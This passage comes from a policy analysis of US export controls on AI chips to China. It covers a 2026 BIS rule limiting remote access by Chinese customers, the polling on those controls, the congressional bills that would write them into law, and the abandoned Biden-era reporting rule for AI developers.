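12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore use up to 757 H100s for Chinese customers without a licence. This is less than half the number the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year. At full rated speed, 757 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule restricted exports of model weights.

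The limit is also tiny compared with what Chinese companies already rent, which was just over a million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's median estimate. To keep all of that capacity without licences, the companies would have to spread it over more than 1,350 data centres.

BIS anticipated that operators would try to split their chips across sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to "linked data centers" as a group, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. The 2022 definition of a supercomputer had no such provision.

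The new limit still applies to each operator separately, so a Chinese developer could apparently stay under it by renting smaller amounts of computing power from many unrelated operators. That would be awkward for training a large model but workable for running a finished one.

A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

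The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three other changes:

- Exporters need licences to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Sales there to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them.
- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip. How many depends on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.
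- BIS formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. It keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

The second change tightens the foundry rule that Warren and others had complained about during the summer. The third ends 18 months in which BIS declined to enforce the worldwide licensing system in its regulations.

### Gaps and objections

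The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows its users. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat as advanced AI models. But the same chips can be used for both, so BIS will depend on data centre operators to check and report what their Chinese customers are doing.

The rule also covers only data centres outside the United States. ByteDance reportedly trained its Seed models on an American cloud inside the country, and the rule as BIS summarises it would not prevent that. On 12 November a group of senators had asked Commerce to address the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies as well as remote access and smuggling, according to EconoTimes.

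Enforcement will depend heavily on knowing who controls a company, and Megaspeed shows how hard that can be. Alice Huang resigned soon after another firm bought Megaspeed in November 2023, but employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept running it. Singapore's police concluded that she had given officials inaccurate information and played down her role. The new rule requires data centres and exporters to look for indirect Chinese ownership or control, but they have fewer investigative powers than the police.

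Industry lawyers at Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers "contestable", so companies that relied on BIS's old advice may disagree with it about whether their past business was legal. The same thing happened in May 2026, when BIS insisted that sales to Chinese subsidiaries had needed licences all along.

The firm also warns that some of the changes were unexpected and will affect many industries. It singles out the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comment. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. BIS used the same exemption from prior notice as in 2022, so data-centre operators had three days after the filing to read its 132 pages before the new requirements began.

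Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

### Did the scandal cause the rule?

BIS was working on the rule before the scandal. In late August, two months before the first Times story, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were drafting it. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026), a summary from 31 August, mentions Thailand and Singapore as places where Chinese companies rented chips, and both were later on the list of five countries. The House had also passed a bill, introduced by the Republican Michael Lawler in 2025, to extend export controls to remote access.

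*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the "first policy response to the scandal". That description is therefore right about the order of events but misleading about the rule's origin.

But the remote-access rule was still a draft, and the administration could have abandoned it as it had abandoned drafts before. In March 2026 it withdrew one that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Shortly before the filing, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the remote-access rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the department as "rushing"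 to put the restrictions in place.

The timing suggests that the scandal made a difference. Since 2025 the administration had put off several measures against Chinese companies for fear of upsetting Beijing. It issued this one on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Trump may have wanted something to bargain with, but pressure at home is a simpler explanation for the awkward timing.

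The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is strange, because agencies rarely disown their rules in press releases. Perhaps Commerce wanted industry to blame others, or perhaps the White House wanted people to know that it had overruled Commerce.

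The Treasury had changed sides since 2022, when it led the opposition to strict chip controls. Bessent publicly criticized Commerce three days before the filing, so the scandal had probably strengthened the Treasury's position. But the Treasury and the National Security Council may have taken over the drafting before then.

Most likely, public attention hastened the rule and may have saved it from being shelved, but did not produce it. The rule's contents support this. Megaspeed allegedly sent chips to China, which was already illegal, and the new limit on renting does nothing to punish or detect that. The licences for Singapore and Malaysia are more relevant to the alleged offence, but a government starting from the Megaspeed allegations would more naturally have begun with an Entity List entry or more investigators.

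The scandal is also better evidence for Culpepper's theory than the events of 2025. Nvidia won concessions while the fight involved mainly politicians and specialists, and the government tightened the rules once the story reached a mass audience. But that audience was following the fall of a famous executive, and the midterm elections had taken place on 3 November, before most of the coverage, so legislators had little reason to expect voters to punish them over data centres in Malaysia.

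Trump's remarks at a White House briefing on 20 November showed what policy made in front of that audience could look like. According to EconoTimes, he said his administration would not let data centres go abroad because China would end up with all of them. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them abroad, gave no details, and said he had not told his own officials. The rule that had taken effect the day before allowed such data centres under conditions that officials had spent months drafting.

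## Did the lack of public backing make the rules easier to undo?

The chip controls were easy to relax mainly because the president could change them without Congress. Stronger public backing might have made that politically harder for him, but most of the controls survived without it. By early December 2026, Congress was close to writing some of them into law.

### The case that quiet rules don't last

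A president can loosen an export control through the same procedure that created it, with no vote and no advance notice, so he has to worry only about people who might punish him for it. Pensioners notice a cut in the state pension and vote against whoever made it. By contrast, if the chip controls work, every American benefits a little, but nobody can see the benefit because it consists of things China failed to build. The costs fall on a few companies that know how much revenue they have lost. The controls have determined opponents and few organised supporters, so the next president can trade them for something he wants more. Trump's reversals on the H20 and H200 seem to fit this argument well.

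The rest of the record fits it less well:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for AI chips (2022, 2023) | In force, but BIS considers the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment (2022–2024) | In force |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory (2024) | In force |
| Foundry due diligence rule (January 2025) | In force after a disputed gap, and stricter since November 2026 |
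| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 |

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) confirms that in May 2026 advanced AI chips still needed export licences, with no presumption that BIS would grant them.

A lack of public support seems to matter mainly when someone powerful wants the rule removed. The equipment controls lasted better than the chip controls, though voters probably knew even less about them. This is because American toolmakers were mostly asking Washington to restrict their foreign rivals too, while Nvidia wanted to sell more chips and could reach a president who wanted a deal with China.

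Even Trump seems to have expected some political backlash. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that it ran "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The White House would have had little reason to boast about being strict if it thought nobody cared, though it may have been thinking of legislators more than voters.

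### What voters told pollsters

Americans tend to favour restrictions when a pollster describes them, but many have no firm opinion. In April 2025, the month Trump stopped H20 sales, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of "foreign policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI". *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports that 40 per cent approved (18 per cent strongly), 17 per cent disapproved and 44 per cent did neither.

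American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban all AI chip sales to China, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,000 registered voters in May 2026. Respondents read a statement that the United States was far ahead in AI chips, along with arguments for and against selling them to China. The survey then offered a compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. Fifty-eight per cent wanted no sales, 33 per cent would sell only the older chips and 9 per cent would sell the best ones.

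The wording was fairly balanced, but respondents could not say they were unsure. People like the 44 per cent in the middle of Verasight's scale had to pick a side, which may explain much of the difference between the two polls. A third of voters chose something close to Trump's policy on the H200.

The same survey asked what Trump should seek at his coming summit with Xi. Voters preferred a deal for more economic cooperation to a hard line, by 66 to 12 per cent. Even those who gave consistently hostile answers on China preferred a deal, by 55 to 24. A president who eased chip controls in exchange for a deal could therefore claim to be giving voters what they wanted.

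The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit, polled 1,023 likely voters online on 18 June 2026 about three bills then before Congress. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* gives these results:

- 66 per cent supported the AI OVERWATCH Act and 13 per cent opposed it.
- 63 per cent supported the MATCH Act, on allied equipment controls, and 14 per cent opposed it.
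- 60 per cent supported the Chip Security Act and 15 per cent opposed it.

Respondents heard one sentence about each bill before giving an opinion. The full questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines*, describes OVERWATCH as a bill to "strengthen congressional oversight" of chip exports to "countries of concern". It mentions no cost or objection. The description of the MATCH Act refers to rules that American companies "adopted", although their government imposed them. Between 21 and 24 per cent of respondents were still unsure after hearing the descriptions.

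Someone who has never heard of a bill can sincerely support it when a pollster describes it, then soon forget it. Salience depends on whether people would raise the subject themselves. A pollster could measure it by asking voters to name the country's most important problems, or by asking whether a candidate's position on chip exports would change their vote. The institute asked neither question. It found that 64 per cent would put national security ahead of chip sales, but this ranking of two policy goals doesn't show how much chip policy matters to them.

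Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* suggests that few people follow the race closely. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and 43 per cent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. But 36 per cent thought China was more advanced, 33 per cent weren't sure and only 12 per cent thought the United States was ahead, although American models led in most tests. Voters who think China is ahead may still want to restrict it, but they are unlikely to notice whether a particular chip sale narrows the American lead.

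All of these polls came before the Nvidia scandal of November 2026, so opinions may since have hardened.

### Three bills

Members of Congress tried to take some of the president's discretion away. Besides the MATCH Act, they put forward three main bills:

| Bill | Main provision | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get the first chance to buy advanced chips | Passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the defence bill, but dropped from the final version |
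| Chip Security Act | Exporters must check where advanced chips go | Leaders of both houses have agreed to put it in the new defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of the best chips to China for a time, and a review by Congress of other licences | The same |

The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025) would have let a company sell chips to China only after publishing the terms of the sale and giving Americans 15 business days to buy the chips instead. The company would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, and BIS would have had to refuse the licence if it didn't. Since demand for the best chips exceeded supply, the bill might have stopped many sales. It also covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The H20 reaches about 4,000, so the bill would have closed the gap that the 2023 formulas left.

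Microsoft, a large buyer of AI chips, supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the bill (Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)). Chip buyers and sellers fought over a technical bill while voters paid no attention, and the sellers won, much as Culpepper would expect. A month later, BIS included milder protections for American customers in its H200 rule.

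The Chip Security Act, which targets diversion, might require exporters to use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more staff and $12 million through 2031. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. Technology trade groups opposed it in a September letter to congressional leaders. They argued, Roll Call reports, that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would put off foreign customers. Nvidia has since adopted part of the approach voluntarily. According to Faisal, it announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software.

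The Senate did pass one narrower bill by itself, U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), which would reward people who report smuggling.

Republicans introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on 18 December 2025 in direct response to the H200 decision, which Trump had announced ten days earlier. By July 2026 Senator Jim Banks had got it into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)), so the scandal did not create the bill. But the scandal may have won over Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed. He first signalled his support for the package of chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He did so on the same day that he chaired a televised Senate hearing with Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive 11 days after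 he resigned.

Both houses still had to vote, and Trump had to sign. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicts that Trump would sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group, gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

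If they pass, Congress will have made the controls harder to undo, with little help from voters. The annual defence bill is so large, and so sure to pass, that its sponsors can use it to legislate on chips without persuading the public.

### Would a statute have bound the president?

A law that simply forbade certain sales would have bound Trump most tightly. The June 2026 version of OVERWATCH, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), told BIS to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" data-centre chip to a Chinese company. A chip was restricted if it met either of these conditions:

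- TPP of 21,000 or more; or
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 21 or more.

For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limits were much lower, starting at a TPP of 4,800, so Nvidia could not have designed a new chip to fall just under 21,000. It had used that approach with the A800, which it designed to fall under the 2022 limits.

But the June text would have let sales of the H200, which was already on the market, continue subject to review. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.4, so it would have stayed just below both of the higher limits. The text came closer to writing Trump's December 2025 compromise into law than to restoring the 2022 limits.

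The review would give Congress less power than it appears to. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, compares the review to the process that the United States has used for arms sales since 1976. BIS would send Congress each proposed licence, certify that the sale would not help China's military, and wait 30 days. Under the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), Congress could block the licence only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. In 2019, Congress passed three such resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

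Congress would still get information in time to act on it. The June text lets a resolution state the number of chips and name the final user, which legislators had to keep confidential for much of 2026. It would also have cancelled all licences for Chinese buyers, including those for hundreds of thousands of H200s and other chips.

The ban on the best chips has also become shorter. A House committee approved a version in January that would have lasted at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). By December the minimum was 18 months, Faisal reports. If that period starts when the bill becomes law, it could end in the summer of 2028, while Trump is still president. Trump had already ruled out Blackwell sales, so the ban would matter mainly if he changed his mind.

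A law also needs somebody to enforce it. The 2018 act already forbade fees for export licences, but Trump still demanded a share of Nvidia's revenue. OVERWATCH would add a section to the same act. Because that act keeps most BIS decisions out of court, a company or citizen might have trouble suing over a breach.

Legislation in 2022 could also have made the rules slower to tighten. If Congress had written that year's thresholds into law, the A800 would have stayed legal until Congress amended them, which could easily have taken longer than the year BIS needed. OVERWATCH is meant to avoid this delay by letting BIS change the technical limits after a waiting period, but a future administration could use the same power to loosen them.

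### Did anyone consent?

Some critics object to how officials made the controls, whether or not they last. Critics on the left accuse effective altruists of steering the policy. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid to start CSET, whose scholars then helped design the rules from inside the White House. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked at an Oxford institute that studied threats to human survival. In the critics' view, a small group with unusual beliefs and a billionaire's money helped start an economic cold war without consulting the people it would harm.

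The links and CSET's influence were real, but they don't show that the policy would have been very different without effective altruism. The first Trump administration had already restricted Huawei and SMIC, and officials such as Alan Estevez supported the rules for conventional military reasons.

The scholars had also argued for controls openly. Matheny urged a House committee in September 2020 to restrict chipmaking equipment together with allies, and Saif Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021. The charge is fairest when applied to the published rule, which left out some of its designers' reasons, so legislators and voters could not judge those reasons.

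Defenders reply that elected leaders approved the policy. Congress delegated the power in 2018, Biden chose between his departments' positions, and members of both parties welcomed the result. This is a good answer to the claim that a network of experts imposed its will on the government, but a weaker one to the complaint about public consent, because most of the praise came after the rules took effect.

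If an elected president's approval made the controls legitimate, as their defenders argue, then it also made their relaxation legitimate, since Trump approved the H200 sales under the same act. Senator Elizabeth Warren avoids this problem by arguing that Congress should set AI export policy through legislation, not leave it to talks between the administration, China and technology executives. By that principle, Congress should also have voted on the controls in 2022, but there is little sign that either party wanted a vote then.

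### A quiet rule for American developers

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have required AI developers in the United States to tell the government about their largest training runs and computing clusters. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) explains that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed the Commerce Department to collect this information under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

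According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months if those plans included either of the following:

- a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train; or
- a cluster with links of at least 300 gigabits per second that could perform 10^20 operations per second.

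An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second, so reaching the second limit takes about 101,000 of them. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. The rule therefore applied only to the largest developers and asked them only for information, a far lighter burden than losing the Chinese market.

Even so, BIS did not finish the rule before Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 131 days after the proposal appeared. BIS has shown no public sign of reviving the rule.

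The reporting rule was not aimed at a foreign adversary, which probably explains part of the difference. Fear of China gave both parties a reason to support the chip controls and let BIS put them into force before asking for comments. The reporting rule began as an ordinary proposal, so it was unfinished when the administration changed.

But the Diffusion Rule was undone even though BIS had justified it partly by the risk of diversion to China. Unlike the 2022 controls, the reporting rule also rested on an executive order that the Republican platform had promised to repeal. Biden had signed that order with much publicity, which made it an easier target in the campaign. The reporting rule and the 2022 controls differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of having an adversary.

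Voters may have cared at least as much about rules for American AI companies as about China. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that guardrails on AI were more popular than American leadership over China in technology in a March 2026 survey. A coalition of artists' groups that campaigns on AI paid for the survey, so it had an interest in that result. If the finding is right, the rule that was undone may have been closer to what voters wanted than the China controls that survived.
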